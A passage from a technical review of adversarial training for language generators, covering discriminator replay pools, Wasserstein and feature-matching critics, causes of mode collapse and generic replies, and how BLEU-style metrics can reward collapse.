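- Training first against a simple discriminator and later against a more complex one failed. They suspected that a discriminator trained separately from the generator would be badly matched to it.
- On the small Penn Treebank corpus, the discriminator quickly overfitted. Discriminators that read sentences in both directions also tended to overfit.
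- Combining several discriminators gave no improvement, even when simple ones were meant to catch obvious faults such as repeated words.
- Training against past versions of the generator and discriminator gave no improvement either.

### Training on earlier answers

*Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) did find a benefit from past output. It extends the method of *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, which trains the discriminator only on the teacher's answers and the student's current ones. Once a type of mistake becomes rare, the discriminator gets little training on it and may no longer recognise it if it returns.

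Ma and colleagues therefore draw half of each discriminator batch from the latest 4,096 comparisons, which cover about 16 training steps. The batch size stays the same, and the student still trains only on its new answers.

Their theoretical argument starts from the ideal score under the pairwise loss. If $\tau(y)$ is the teacher's probability of giving answer $y$, and $q(y)$ is that answer's share of the student answers the discriminator trains on, the ideal score is

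$$s^*(y) = \log \frac{\tau(y)}{q(y)} + c$$

where $c$ is the same for all answers to a prompt. Mixing in earlier answers changes $q$, and so changes the reward.

In their example, the teacher gives answer A 80% of the time and answer B 20%. The student currently gives A only 20% of the time, but the pool contains equal numbers of both. If the discriminator is trained on current answers alone, the ideal one scores A above B by $\log 16$, or 2.77. If half the answers come from the pool, A makes up 35% of the mix and the gap shrinks to 2.01. The reward therefore changes less when the student changes suddenly.

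With only two kinds of answer, GRPO's normalisation would cancel this difference. The pool matters when it changes the order of the scores or the relative gaps between them, which requires at least three different scores.

The pool also introduces a bias. Suppose the student already gives A 80% of the time, like the teacher, while the pool still contains equal numbers of A and B. A and B should now earn the same reward, but the mixture contains only 65% A, so A still scores 0.77 higher and the student would overshoot. Ma and colleagues prove that the pool makes the reward more accurate if it reduces the variance by more than the squared bias it adds. They assume this condition rather than measure it. A short pool should keep the bias small, because recent answers resemble current ones.

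They trained students with 7 and 8 billion weights on answers from GPT-5 Chat and compared them on four test sets. Three other language models acted as judges, rating each student answer and a reference answer from 1 to 10. The student's score was its rating as a percentage of the sum of the two ratings. The pool raised the average score across the test sets by 1.0 to 2.0 points, depending on the student and judge. Scores were higher with the pool in all 24 combinations of student, judge and test set, but these were not independent tests because they shared prompts and references.

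The next table shows the discriminator's accuracy on new answers in one pair of runs, measured before each of 748 updates.

| | Current answers only | Half from the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy | 0.894 | 0.903 |
| Standard deviation | 0.087 | 0.068 |
| Lowest accuracy | 0.414 | 0.461 |
| Times below chance (0.5) | 6 | 1 |

The pool made the discriminator steadier without making it less accurate on average. Comparing two answers is easier than classifying one, so an accuracy of 0.9 on pairs is not directly comparable to the thresholds of 0.75 or 0.8 in other systems. If the scores of both models' answers followed normal distributions with equal spread, it would correspond to about 0.82 on single answers.

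Several things could explain why ScratchGAN did not benefit from past opponents. It was already stable, so there may have been little forgetting to prevent. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues also brought back past versions of both networks, while Ma and colleagues reused only recent answers. A gain of one or two points is also easy to miss. No experiment has tested these explanations directly.

It is also unclear how far back the pool should reach. Bou and colleagues draw a third of the discriminator's examples from the last 500 batches, and Damani and colleagues draw half from a random sample of all earlier correct answers. A pool that reaches further back protects against older mistakes but, by the density-ratio argument, can bias the reward more.

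### Restricting what the discriminator reads

A discriminator can rely on a shallow cue without overfitting. If generated stories really are longer than human ones, length will also separate them in new data, so dropout or weight decay will not remove that cue.

Damani and colleagues tested a more direct remedy on story writing. One discriminator read whole stories, and another read short descriptions of their plot, style and tone that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had written. The first relied heavily on length, and the generator's stories swung between long and short during training. Training with the second was steadier, and the stories earned higher rewards from a separate judge of story quality.

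The swings probably happened because the generator overcorrected. When its stories were too long, the discriminator rewarded shorter ones, and the generator kept shortening them until the discriminator learned to classify very short stories as generated too. The reward then pushed the length back up.

Length can also be a helpful cue for the discriminator. ScratchGAN's generator at first wrote too few short sentences and too few long ones. Adding each token's position to the discriminator's input brought its distribution of sentence lengths closer to that of real text.

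In tasks such as bug fixing, Damani and colleagues also exclude generated answers that fail the automatic check from the discriminator's training data. Otherwise the discriminator could recognise many generated answers just by their errors, which the check already penalises.

Such restrictions require someone to decide in advance which differences matter. A description of a story's plot and tone can leave out clumsy sentences and repeated phrases, so the generator gets little training signal to correct them.

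## Do Wasserstein, feature-matching and optimal-transport critics give a better signal?

Wasserstein, feature-matching and optimal-transport critics are discriminators that estimate the distance between real and generated text, so they can give a better signal when the two barely overlap. An ordinary discriminator only classifies, and once it separates the two perfectly, its scores no longer show how close a generated text is to real text. For text, the benefit depends on having a useful distance between sentences and on getting the critic's derivatives back to the generator, both of which have proved difficult.

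### Distance without overlap

Against an ideal discriminator, the original GAN objective amounts to minimising the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, which compares both distributions with their average, $m = (p + q)/2$:

$$\text{JS}(p, q) = \frac{1}{2} \sum_x p(x) \log \frac{p(x)}{m(x)} + \frac{1}{2} \sum_x q(x) \log \frac{q(x)}{m(x)}$$

Suppose all real data lie at the point 0 on a line and all generated data lie at the point $\theta$. If the points differ, the average of the two distributions gives each point a probability of one half. The KL divergence from each distribution to the average is then $\log 2$, and so is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is the mean of the two. It is about 0.69 whether $\theta$ is 10 or 0.01 and falls to 0 only when the points coincide, so it gives the generator no signal to move closer.

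The Wasserstein distance, also called the earth mover's distance, is the least work it takes to turn one distribution into the other. Work here means the amount of probability moved times how far it moves:

$$W(p, q) = \min_{\gamma} \, \mathbb{E}_{(x, y) \sim \gamma} \, \|x - y\|$$

Here $\gamma$ ranges over all ways of pairing real data with generated data. In the example everything has to move by $|\theta|$, so the distance is 10 in the first case and 0.01 in the second. *Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) gives a similar example with parallel lines and proves that, under mild conditions, the Wasserstein distance changes continuously with the generator's weights, while the JS divergence can jump.

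Nobody can search all pairings of two large distributions, but the same distance has a dual form that a network can approximate:

$$W(p, q) = \max_{\|f\|_L \leq 1} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}[f(x)]$$

The function $f$ is the critic. The constraint on it, called a Lipschitz constraint, means that the scores of two inputs can differ by at most the distance between them. In the example, the best critic's score rises with slope 1 from the generated point to the real one, a total difference of $|\theta|$. A classifier has no such limit, so it can score the real point 1 and the generated point 0 and be flat around both.

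Arjovsky and colleagues therefore recommended training the critic as far as possible before each generator update. They argued that this also makes mode collapse impossible, because collapse comes from training a generator against a fixed discriminator. That is only one cause of collapse, and the argument holds only if the critic estimates the distance accurately. In *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017), a critic trained on only 1,000 images of digits overfitted faster than the generator, and its distance estimate became unreliable.

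### The gradient penalty

The first Wasserstein GANs enforced the constraint by clipping every critic weight to between −0.01 and 0.01, which Arjovsky and colleagues themselves called "a clearly terrible way" to do it. Gulrajani and colleagues found that clipped critics learned overly simple functions and that their gradients vanished or exploded unless the clipping threshold was carefully tuned. They replaced clipping with a penalty in the critic's loss:

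$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}[f(x)] + \lambda \, \mathbb{E}_{\hat{x}}\left[\left(\|\nabla f(\hat{x})\| - 1\right)^2\right]$$

Each $\hat{x}$ is a random point on the line between a real sample and a generated one, and $\lambda$ is 10. The penalty pushes the critic's slope towards 1 at these points because an ideal critic has a slope of 1 along the lines that join matched points.

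The penalty worked well for images. Gulrajani and colleagues trained 200 randomly chosen architectures with the Wasserstein loss and penalty, and again with the standard GAN loss. They counted a run as successful if it scored above 5 on a standard measure of image quality. 147 architectures succeeded only with the Wasserstein loss and penalty, 42 succeeded with both methods, and none succeeded only with the standard loss.

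### How far apart are two sentences?

The Wasserstein distance between two sources of text depends on how we choose to measure the distance between individual sentences. If each word is represented as a list of zeros with a single 1, any two different words are $\sqrt{2}$ apart, so "cat" is no closer to "kitten" than to "of". Comparing sentences position by position can also put nearly identical sentences far apart. *Adversarial Feature Matching for Text Generation* (Zhang, Gan and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of "a boy is swimming" and "boy is swimming". Dropping the first word shifts all the others, so the two sentences differ at every position and are as far apart as two unrelated ones.

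If every pair of different sentences is a distance of 1 apart, the Wasserstein distance equals the total variation distance, which stays at its maximum for any two distributions that do not overlap. The Wasserstein distance therefore improves on the JS divergence only if the distance between sentences places better sentences nearer to real text.

The critic's gradient must also reach the generator, which requires a continuous relaxation in which the generator outputs a blend, such as 0.6 "cat", 0.3 "dog" and 0.1 "car", instead of a single word. An ordinary discriminator can reject every such blend, but the Lipschitz constraint limits how much a critic's scores can differ between nearby inputs. This blend is 0.51 away from pure "cat", so their scores can differ by at most 0.51, and for a blend of 0.9, 0.08 and 0.02 the limit is 0.13. Gulrajani and colleagues argue that the critic therefore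 provides a steady gradient from blends towards whole words. But a generator can follow that gradient by becoming more certain of any word, including the wrong one.

A generator trained by policy gradient cannot use the critic's slope, so a Wasserstein critic gives it only a score for each sample. The score is unbounded, but the loss does not prevent the generator's samples from getting nearly equal scores, and the policy gradient is as noisy as before. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues tried a Wasserstein loss for ScratchGAN without success.

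### Generating text one character at a time

Gulrajani and colleagues tested their method on news sentences cut to 32 characters. A convolutional generator turned random noise into 32 probability distributions over characters in one pass, and the critic took these distributions directly as input. The output looked vaguely like English but had many misspellings, as in "It was not the annuas were plogr". They could not get comparable results with the standard GAN loss, though they did not claim that doing so was impossible. They also doubted that the approach would scale beyond a toy model.

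Press, Bar and colleagues (2017), in *Language Generation with Recurrent Generative Adversarial Networks without Pre-training*, kept the loss and replaced both networks with recurrent ones. Trained directly on 32 characters, their system produced mostly question marks and repeated letters. They then added three changes:

- A curriculum started with sequences of one character and slowly raised the maximum to 32.
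- Each batch contained sequences of every length up to the current maximum.
- In "teacher helping", the generator received real text and added only the last character.

The table shows how many of the generated words and word sequences also occurred in a held-out test set.

| System | Single words | Pairs | Triples | Four words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional (Gulrajani and colleagues) | 64.4% | 25.9% | 5.1% | 0.4% |
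| Recurrent, no changes | 28.8% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Curriculum and varied lengths | 68.1% | 24.5% | 4.4% | 0.5% |
| All three changes | 87.7% | 54.1% | 19.2% | 3.8% |

Every system in the table used a Wasserstein loss with a gradient penalty, so the loss cannot explain the improvement. Most of the gain came with teacher helping, which brings the task close to ordinary next-character prediction. Press and colleagues acknowledge that teacher helping may reintroduce exposure bias. They also got better results with 50 generator updates for every 10 critic updates, although in theory the critic should be trained more.

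The measure is weak, since a version with only varied lengths scored 80.6% on single words even though its sample was mostly isolated letters. The same year, Rajeswar, Subramanian and colleagues (2017) also trained text generators with a GAN objective alone. They wrote in *Adversarial Generation of Natural Language* that adversarial methods still lagged far behind likelihood training.

### Matching features with a kernel

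Feature matching compares sentences by what a network computes from them rather than word by word. In TextGAN, the system that Zhang and colleagues built, a convolutional discriminator turns each sentence into 900 features. The generator does not try to raise the discriminator's score. It minimises the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the features of real and generated sentences:

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x, x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y, y')] - 2 \, \mathbb{E}[k(x, y)]$$

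Here $x$ and $x'$ are the features of two real sentences, and $y$ and $y'$ are those of two generated ones. The kernel $k$ measures similarity, which is 1 for identical features and falls towards 0 as they move apart.

The second term penalises repetition. In the language with two equally common sentences, suppose their features are so different that the kernel between them is 0. A generator that writes both equally often has a discrepancy of $0.5 + 0.5 - 1 = 0$. One that writes only "It is raining" has $0.5 + 1 - 1 = 0.5$.

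The kernel can saturate too. Its bandwidth determines how quickly similarity falls with distance, and if it is too small, all distinct sentences have a similarity near 0 and the gradient vanishes. Zhang and colleagues combined five bandwidths near the typical distance between real sentences. A reliable comparison also needs larger batches as the number of features grows, and Zhang and colleagues used batches of 256 and tried compressing the features to 200.

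The discriminator learns to classify sentences, to recover the random noise behind each generated one, and to find features that make the discrepancy large. The generator updates five times for each discriminator update, using a smooth approximation to its choice of words. Both networks are pretrained, the discriminator by learning to detect real sentences in which two words have been swapped.

Zhang and colleagues trained TextGAN on sentences from books and scientific abstracts. They measured quality with BLEU, which counts how many of a text's word sequences, here up to four words long, also occur in reference texts. TextGAN scored 0.13 and SeqGAN 0.04, but these scores don't measure how varied the generated sentences are.

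The discriminator remained dominant even with feature matching. Real and generated sentences had similar averages for the 900 features and generally similar correlations between them, but the discriminator still gave generated sentences only about a 0.05 probability of being real. Zhang and colleagues suspected that the generator was stuck where any small change increased its loss. The feature loss gave the generator a training signal despite the discriminator's accuracy, but the matched statistics missed differences that the discriminator could detect.

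### Pairing sentences by optimal transport

Chen, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Text Generation via Feature-Mover's Distance*, avoided the choice of bandwidth by applying the earth mover's distance to features. They write that on text the gradient of an ordinary Wasserstein critic still vanishes after a few iterations, with either clipping or a gradient penalty. Their system, FM-GAN, works in four steps:

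1. A convolutional network computes features $f_i$ for $n$ real sentences and $g_j$ for $n$ generated ones.
2. The cost $c(f_i, g_j)$ of pairing two sentences is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their features.
3. An iterative algorithm finds the cheapest plan $T$ for moving one set onto the other. Every sentence carries a weight of $1/n$, and all of it has to go somewhere:

$$\text{FMD} = \min_{T \geq 0} \sum_{i,j} T_{ij} \, c(f_i, g_j), \qquad \sum_j T_{ij} = \sum_i T_{ij} = \frac{1}{n}$$

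4. With the plan held fixed, the generator changes its sentences to lower the cost, and the feature network changes its features to raise it.

The condition on the weights discourages collapse. If a real batch contains both sentences of the two-sentence language equally often but the generator writes only "It is raining", half the weight has to move from one sentence to the other. With a cost of 1 between them, the distance is 0.5. If each generated sentence were matched to its nearest real neighbour instead, the distance would be zero.

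Small batches weaken this signal. Two random batches from the same source rarely match exactly, so even a perfect generator has a positive distance. In the two-sentence language, that distance averages 0.375 for batches of two sentences and about 0.035 for batches of 256, compared with 0.5 for the collapsed generator. Real text has far more possible sentences, so most are missing from any given batch, and the generator is penalized little for not producing them.

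Chen and colleagues compared several systems on image captions and asked ten people to rate news sentences from 0 to 5. Self-BLEU is the BLEU score of generated sentences measured against other generated sentences, so a high value means repetitive output. Both BLEU columns use sequences of up to four words.

| System | BLEU, captions | Self-BLEU, captions | Human rating, news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood training | 0.389 | 0.232 | 2.54 |
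| SeqGAN | 0.361 | 0.278 | 2.55 |
| LeakGAN | 0.602 | 0.689 | 3.41 |
| TextGAN | 0.484 | 0.217 | 3.03 |
| FM-GAN | 0.618 | 0.325 | 3.72 |
| Real sentences | – | – | 4.21 |

FM-GAN had the best quality but more repetition than likelihood training, and lowering the temperature also raises both quality and repetition. When Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues compared systems across a range of temperatures, likelihood training beat FM-GAN.

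FM-GAN's news sentences were often locally fluent without meaning much. One begins "It was a great thing for us to be in the case". The feature network may explain this, because it processes windows of a few words and keeps only the strongest response to each pattern, wherever it occurs. Such features capture which phrases a sentence contains much better than whether those phrases make sense together.

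Other tests of TextGAN were far less favourable. *Texygen* (2018), which introduced a benchmark for text generators, found that TextGAN suffered serious mode collapse and tended to produce short sentences. On captions, Self-BLEU with sequences of up to five words was 0.746 for TextGAN and 0.408 for likelihood training. On news, Lu and colleagues measured BLEU with sequences of up to two words at 0.205 for TextGAN and 0.724 for SeqGAN, but Chen and colleagues reported 0.777 for TextGAN on the same corpus.

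Differences in implementation probably explain much of this gap. Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues found that most official implementations of language GANs were prone to extreme mode collapse, which made published results hard to reproduce. Adding a repetition penalty to the loss evidently did not reliably prevent collapse.

### Frozen features and large language models

Recent work applies feature matching to pretrained language models without training a discriminator. Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026), in *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, take a frozen copy of the model before fine-tuning and use its internal activations as features, $\phi$. For each passage of real text, the generator writes $n$ continuations $y_1, \dots, y_n$. The reward compares each one with the real continuation $y$ and with the other samples:

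$$r_j = 2 \, \phi(y_j) \cdot \phi(y) - \frac{2}{n - 1} \sum_{i \neq j} \phi(y_j) \cdot \phi(y_i)$$

The first term rewards similarity to the real text, and the second penalises similarity to the other samples. Policy-gradient updates with this reward reduce the squared distance between the average features of real and generated continuations. This distance is the MMD with a dot product as its kernel. The updates don't need the reward's derivative with respect to the words, so the generator can sample ordinary tokens instead of blends of tokens.

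Suppose a prompt has two equally common answers, A and B, whose feature vectors have length 1 and a dot product of 0. If the generator almost always writes A, another A gets an average reward of −1 and a rare B gets 1. The reward favours B, but only when the generator samples it.

Jelassi and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on programming problems and compared feature matching with likelihood training and with reinforcement learning that used unit tests as the reward. Cross-entropy in the table is the average negative log-likelihood of held-out solutions, so lower is better.

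| Training | Solved at first attempt | Solved within 16 attempts | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.4% | 71.5% | 0.338 |
| Likelihood training | 48.3% | 72.8% | 0.289 |
| Unit tests as reward | 53.5% | 75.2% | 0.774 |
| Feature matching | 54.8% | 77.1% | 0.207 |

A model trained with feature matching solved about as many coding problems as one trained on unit tests, even though feature matching runs no tests, and it did not get worse at predicting real code. The best runs added a small likelihood term, but cross-entropy still fell to about 0.25 without that term. All methods ran for two epochs, although a feature-matching update takes longer than a likelihood update. Feature matching also outperformed both alternatives on the main quality measure for translation.

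A frozen network cannot overfit or become dominant during training. Freezing is also less risky here than with an ordinary discriminator, because the generator matches a target instead of maximizing a score. But the generator gets no signal about differences between real and generated text that the features miss. Damani and colleagues also match chosen features, such as a description of a story's plot, but they use a classifier trained alongside the generator, which can still saturate.

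It is unclear how much the features in Jelassi and colleagues' experiments captured meaning. Replacing the pretrained feature network with one with random weights hurt only modestly, and a network with 7 billion weights did no better than the one with 1.5 billion. Rescaling the features to keep a few directions from dominating mattered more.

The generator wrote only eight tokens at a time during training, which gave the discriminator little evidence. The improvement in feature matching persisted for longer continuations, but the experiments did not train on texts long enough for real and generated text to become almost completely separable.

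## Why do generators fall back on short, repetitive or generic text?

Generators fall back on short, repetitive or generic text because it is a safe way to earn reward. Such text gives the discriminator little evidence that it is generated, and policy-gradient training pushes the generator to produce more of whatever already scores well. A discriminator that keeps learning should lower the score of overused text, but this can happen too late.

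### Against a fixed discriminator, one text is best

Suppose a generator can write three restaurant reviews, each of which makes up a third of real text. The current discriminator is slightly inaccurate. It scores "The food was very good" at 0.6, "The ribs were dry but the beans were great" at 0.5 and "Our waiter forgot the bread twice" at 0.4. If the generator writes them with probabilities $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$, its average reward is

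$$0.6 \, q_1 + 0.5 \, q_2 + 0.4 \, q_3$$

A generator that writes each review equally often gets an average score of 0.5. Moving probability from any review to a higher-scoring one raises the average, up to a maximum of 0.6 when the generator writes only the first review. The same holds for any number of texts, however small the top text's lead, because an average cannot exceed its largest member. Variety adds nothing to the reward, and the discriminator's errors determine which text scores highest.

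The outcome therefore depends on which network adapts last. The generator does best by matching the data if the discriminator adapts fully to its every change, but by repeating one text if it can adapt fully to a fixed discriminator. In practice, training alternates between updating the two networks and can end up near either result.

### Early winners get sampled more

A policy gradient can also narrow the output when no text is better than another. Suppose all three reviews score 0.5 and the generator is equally likely to produce each at the start. It samples one review per update and uses no baseline. The table shows what happens if it draws the first review three times. The learning rate, applied to the logits of the three reviews, is set to 2, which is large enough to make the effect visible.

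| | First review | Second review | Third review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| After one update | 58% | 21% | 21% |
| After two | 72% | 14% | 14% |
| After three | 80% | 10% | 10% |

Each win makes the next more likely, so the chance that the same review wins all three draws is 41%, compared with 11% if the shares had stayed equal.

A baseline of 0.5 would stop this drift, because every advantage would be zero. It would not help the generator learn a good text that it rarely samples. If the third review started to receive a higher reward than the others, a batch of four samples would still miss it 66% of the time, and the generator would learn nothing about it from that batch.

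In *Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation*, Li, Monroe and colleagues (2017) trained a generator to reply to lines of film dialogue. When they used only the discriminator's reward, the generator's perplexity rose sharply after a few hours, even though it was pretrained. They explain that once the generator gets worse by accident, the discriminator rejects nearly everything it writes. The low rewards indicate that its replies are bad, but the generator has almost no chance of sampling a good one. To counter this, they followed each adversarial update with a likelihood update on the human reply.

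### Short and repeated text gives less away

Every additional token is another chance to make a mistake. If each token has a 2% chance of revealing that the text is generated, a text of $n$ tokens escapes detection with probability $0.98^n$. That is 90% for 5 tokens, 67% for 20 and 36% for 50. A generator rewarded only for undetected texts could more than double its reward by stopping after 5 tokens instead of 50.

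However, the discriminator can also use length as a cue. If 10% of real replies have five tokens but 60% of generated ones do, an ideal discriminator that measured only length would score a five-token reply at 0.14. Stopping early should therefore help the generator mainly where short real texts are common, as in film dialogue. Li and colleagues removed all replies of fewer than five tokens from their training data and found that this clearly improved output quality.

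Adversarial training can shorten or lengthen text. *Diversity-Promoting GAN* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2018) compared SeqGAN with likelihood training on three tasks. SeqGAN produced 7% fewer words for Yelp restaurant reviews, but 23% more for Amazon food reviews and 3% more for film dialogue.

A generator can also fill a long text by repeating a phrase that the discriminator already accepts. Guan, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generation of Synthetic Electronic Medical Record Text*, describe generators that produce short repeated parts to earn high scores, and they attribute this to REINFORCE. The discriminator's design may also contribute. Their best discriminator was a convolutional network that keeps only the strongest response to each word pattern, wherever it occurs. A second copy of an accepted phrase adds almost no new patterns, so it has little risk of lowering the score unless the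 network has learned that real texts contain more distinct patterns.

Guan and colleagues trained generators on 40-word extracts from Chinese hospital records. Self-BLEU, which measures similarity between generated texts but not repetition within one, was 0.927 for both likelihood training and SeqGAN, and 0.918 for their own system. Adversarial training therefore made little difference to how similar the records were. They report that alternating adversarial and likelihood updates reduced mode collapse, but they did not measure that effect separately.

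### Generic replies fit almost anywhere

A specific reply that fits one context well may make no sense in another. Suppose a dialogue generator's specific replies suit the context 40% of the time, and the discriminator scores suitable ones at 0.8 and unsuitable ones at 0.1. Their average reward is 0.38. If "I don't know" scores 0.5 after almost any line, its average reward is higher, even though a suitable specific reply would always score more.

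The samples that Li and colleagues published contain many generic replies. One version of their system answered "i don't know what to do" to a question about paying for suits, to "so they just let him go?" and to "i had 'em when i started". Another version answered "i don't think so" to a remark about a pet snake flushed down the toilet and to one about someone's eyes being too big for his stomach. A model trained only on likelihood also answered "i don't think so", so adversarial training did not introduce the problem. Generic replies still appeared even though Li and colleagues lowered the learning rate for dull replies in the training data.

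The system was still an improvement on an earlier one. Crowd workers preferred its single replies in 62% of cases and the earlier system's in 18%. But although its replies may have been safer than the generator's other options, a separately trained evaluator could tell them from human ones with about 90% accuracy, compared with 95% for a likelihood-trained model that always picked the most probable word.

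People do not always accept generic text either. When Gârbacea and colleagues asked participants to judge product reviews, some gave vagueness as a reason for calling a review fake.

### Rewarding novelty

Xu and colleagues thought that an ordinary discriminator could not train a generator to write specific text. On restaurant reviews, SeqGAN's discriminator was 98.35% accurate. It gave "Love it!" and "Both had the brisket and it was delicious" nearly the same reward, close to zero, although the second is much more informative.

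Their system, DP-GAN, replaces the classifier with a language model $D$. The reward for each word is its negative log-probability under that model:

$$R(x_t) = -\log D(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Training lowers this reward on generated text and raises it on real text, so $D$ learns to predict the phrases that the generator overuses. If $D$ gives the next word a probability of 0.5, the reward is 0.69, compared with 6.9 for a probability of 0.001. The reward has no upper limit, so it can still distinguish unusual words from very unusual ones.

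Rewarding improbable text could encourage nonsense, which is also improbable. Xu and colleagues argue that training on real text prevents nonsense from earning high rewards, but the loss lowers the reward only for text that the generator has already produced. The generator also trains on real text, which should help keep it fluent.

| | Likelihood training | SeqGAN | DP-GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews, words | 151,200 | 140,500 | 406,800 |
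| Restaurant reviews, distinct three-word sequences | 6,600 | 6,100 | 49,600 |
| Dialogue, words | 81,100 | 83,400 | 97,300 |
| Dialogue, distinct three-word sequences | 6,300 | 6,500 | 19,100 |

Dialogue is a fairer comparison than reviews, because DP-GAN's dialogue had only 20% more words than the likelihood-trained model's but three times as many distinct sequences. Its reviews were much longer, probably in part because every word earns a positive reward and the rewards add up. Three annotators ranked DP-GAN first for diversity on all three tasks but ranked SeqGAN ahead of it for fluency.

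Given the line "Excellent service, clean, nice ambience", the likelihood-trained model and SeqGAN both produced "Food is very good". DP-GAN's output was more specific, mentioning chicken and beef, but it still contained stock phrases about good food, great service and recommending the place.

### Does reverse KL cause collapse?

In *Toward Diverse Text Generation with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2018) attribute mode collapse partly to the GAN objective. They argue that the Jensen–Shannon divergence contains a reverse KL term, which encourages the generator to stick to safe text and avoid anything absent from the training data.

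Reverse KL is a weak explanation for mode collapse. The term this explanation relies on compares the generator with the average of real and generated text, so it never exceeds $\log 2$, whereas true reverse KL can be infinite. Reverse KL also does not favour dropping real text that the generator can write, and image GANs built on forward KL collapse too.

The remedy that Shi and colleagues propose has a better justification. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from examples of good behaviour, here real texts. They assume that a text's probability grows exponentially with its reward:

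$$p_R(x) = \frac{e^{R(x)}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The generator then maximises its average reward plus its entropy, $H(q) = -\sum_x q(x) \log q(x)$, which is highest when probability is spread evenly. Substituting $R(x) = \log p_R(x) + \log Z$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}[R(x)] + H(q) = -\text{KL}(q \,\|\, p_R) + \log Z$$

The best generator therefore matches $p_R$ instead of writing only the highest-scoring text. With rewards of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, it writes the three restaurant reviews 37%, 33% and 30% of the time. The effect depends on the scale of the rewards. If they were ten times as large, the shares would be 67%, 24% and 9%.

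This objective is itself a reverse KL divergence, but Shi and colleagues argue that $p_R$ is never zero, unlike the distribution of a finite training set, so no text is completely forbidden. The entropy term prevents collapse against a fixed reward by rewarding variety.

They tested the method on image captions. Forward BLEU measures how well generated captions match real ones. Backward BLEU measures how well the generated captions cover real ones, so it falls when a generator leaves things out. Both columns use sequences of up to four words.

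| System | Forward BLEU | Backward BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood training | 0.498 | 0.551 |
| SeqGAN | 0.511 | 0.513 |
| LeakGAN | 0.699 | 0.549 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | 0.586 | 0.660 |
| Real captions | 0.598 | 0.649 |

LeakGAN scored higher than real captions on forward BLEU, which suggests that it kept to common patterns. Shi and colleagues' method came close to real captions on both measures. They credit the entropy term for the variety, but they reported no run without it. Their reward also scores each word separately, which could explain part of the gain.

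### When the correction comes too late

A co-trained discriminator should give overused text a lower reward. If three restaurant reviews are equally common in the real data, but the generator writes the first 80% of the time and the others 10% each, an ideal discriminator scores the first at 0.29 and the others at 0.77. The policy gradient then moves the generator back towards writing all three equally often.

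The correction fails once the alternatives have almost disappeared. If the three reviews make up 99.8%, 0.1% and 0.1% of the generator's output, the two neglected reviews would score nearly 1, but 88% of batches of 64 samples contain only the first review. Every sample in such a batch gets the same reward, so subtracting the batch average as the baseline leaves zero, and the generator doesn't change.

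A generator that moves away from one mode may simply collapse onto another. Liang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generative Adversarial Network Training is a Continual Learning Problem*, show this with real data in eight clusters around a circle. The generator collapsed onto one cluster, the discriminator learned to reject it, and the generator moved on to the next. Eventually it returned to the first. They suggest that the discriminator had by then forgotten what it had learned about that cluster, since it trained only on current samples. *On Catastrophic Forgetting and Mode Collapse in Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) also treats the discriminator's training as a series of changing tasks.

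To test for forgetting, Liang and colleagues saved generated images of digits at several points in a GAN's training, then trained a new discriminator on each set in turn. Its accuracy on the previous set dropped steeply every time. Penalizing changes to the weights that had mattered most for earlier samples reduced this drop and also helped generators match the eight clusters much better.

The benefit for text was less clear. Adding the penalty to TextGAN improved the quality of image captions, raising BLEU from 0.567 to 0.594, but it also made them more alike, raising Self-BLEU from 0.317 to 0.388. This may be because a text generator cannot move gradually from one sentence to another, as a point can move between clusters. Cycling seems more likely in a property that can change gradually, such as story length in Damani and colleagues' experiment.

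Scialom and colleagues found a milder weakness in their summarisation discriminator, which was worse at detecting the generator's earlier output than its current output. It gave current samples an average probability of 0.23 of being human-written, and samples from one epoch earlier 0.31. To guard against cycling, they drew 1% of the discriminator's training examples from earlier output.

Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) took a similar precaution in *Escaping the Verifier*, where they trained a large language model to reason. A critic compared the model's answers with expert ones. To keep the critic from forgetting, they stored every past answer and mixed old comparisons into its training.

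## How is mode collapse measured, and how did language GANs score?

Researchers measure mode collapse by checking how similar generated texts are to one another, or how much of the variety of real text they cover. By most of these measures, the language GANs built between 2016 and 2019 did worse than a likelihood-trained model sampled at a slightly lower temperature. Many early papers had reported that GANs did better because they measured only quality, and a generator can often raise its quality score by collapsing.

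### Quality scores that reward collapse

BLEU, the usual measure of quality, measures how many of the word sequences in generated text also occur in reference texts. BLEU-5 takes the share of sequences that match at each length from one to five words, then computes the geometric mean of those five shares. A generator that produced only one sentence, copied from the references, would get a perfect score.

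A high BLEU score does not show that a text makes sense. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues trained a five-gram model, which chooses each word based only on the previous four, on news sentences. Its BLEU-5 was 20.67 on a scale of 0 to 100, almost the same as the 20.73 of real news sentences, but its samples were very poor. BLEU-5 compares at most five words at a time, and a five-gram model imitates real text well over that distance.

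Real sentences get such low BLEU scores because many of their longer word sequences don't appear in the reference text. A generator can score higher by sticking to common phrases. When Caccia and Larochelle adjusted the temperature of a likelihood-trained model until its BLEU score matched that of real text, its sentences were often incoherent. The sentences were consistently good only when the temperature was low enough to double the BLEU-5 score.

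SeqGAN's synthetic test has a similar weakness. If $p$ is the distribution of the network that generated the training data, called the oracle, and $H(q)$ is the generator's entropy, the negative log-likelihood score equals

$$-\mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}[\log p(x)] = \text{KL}(q \,\|\, p) + H(q)$$

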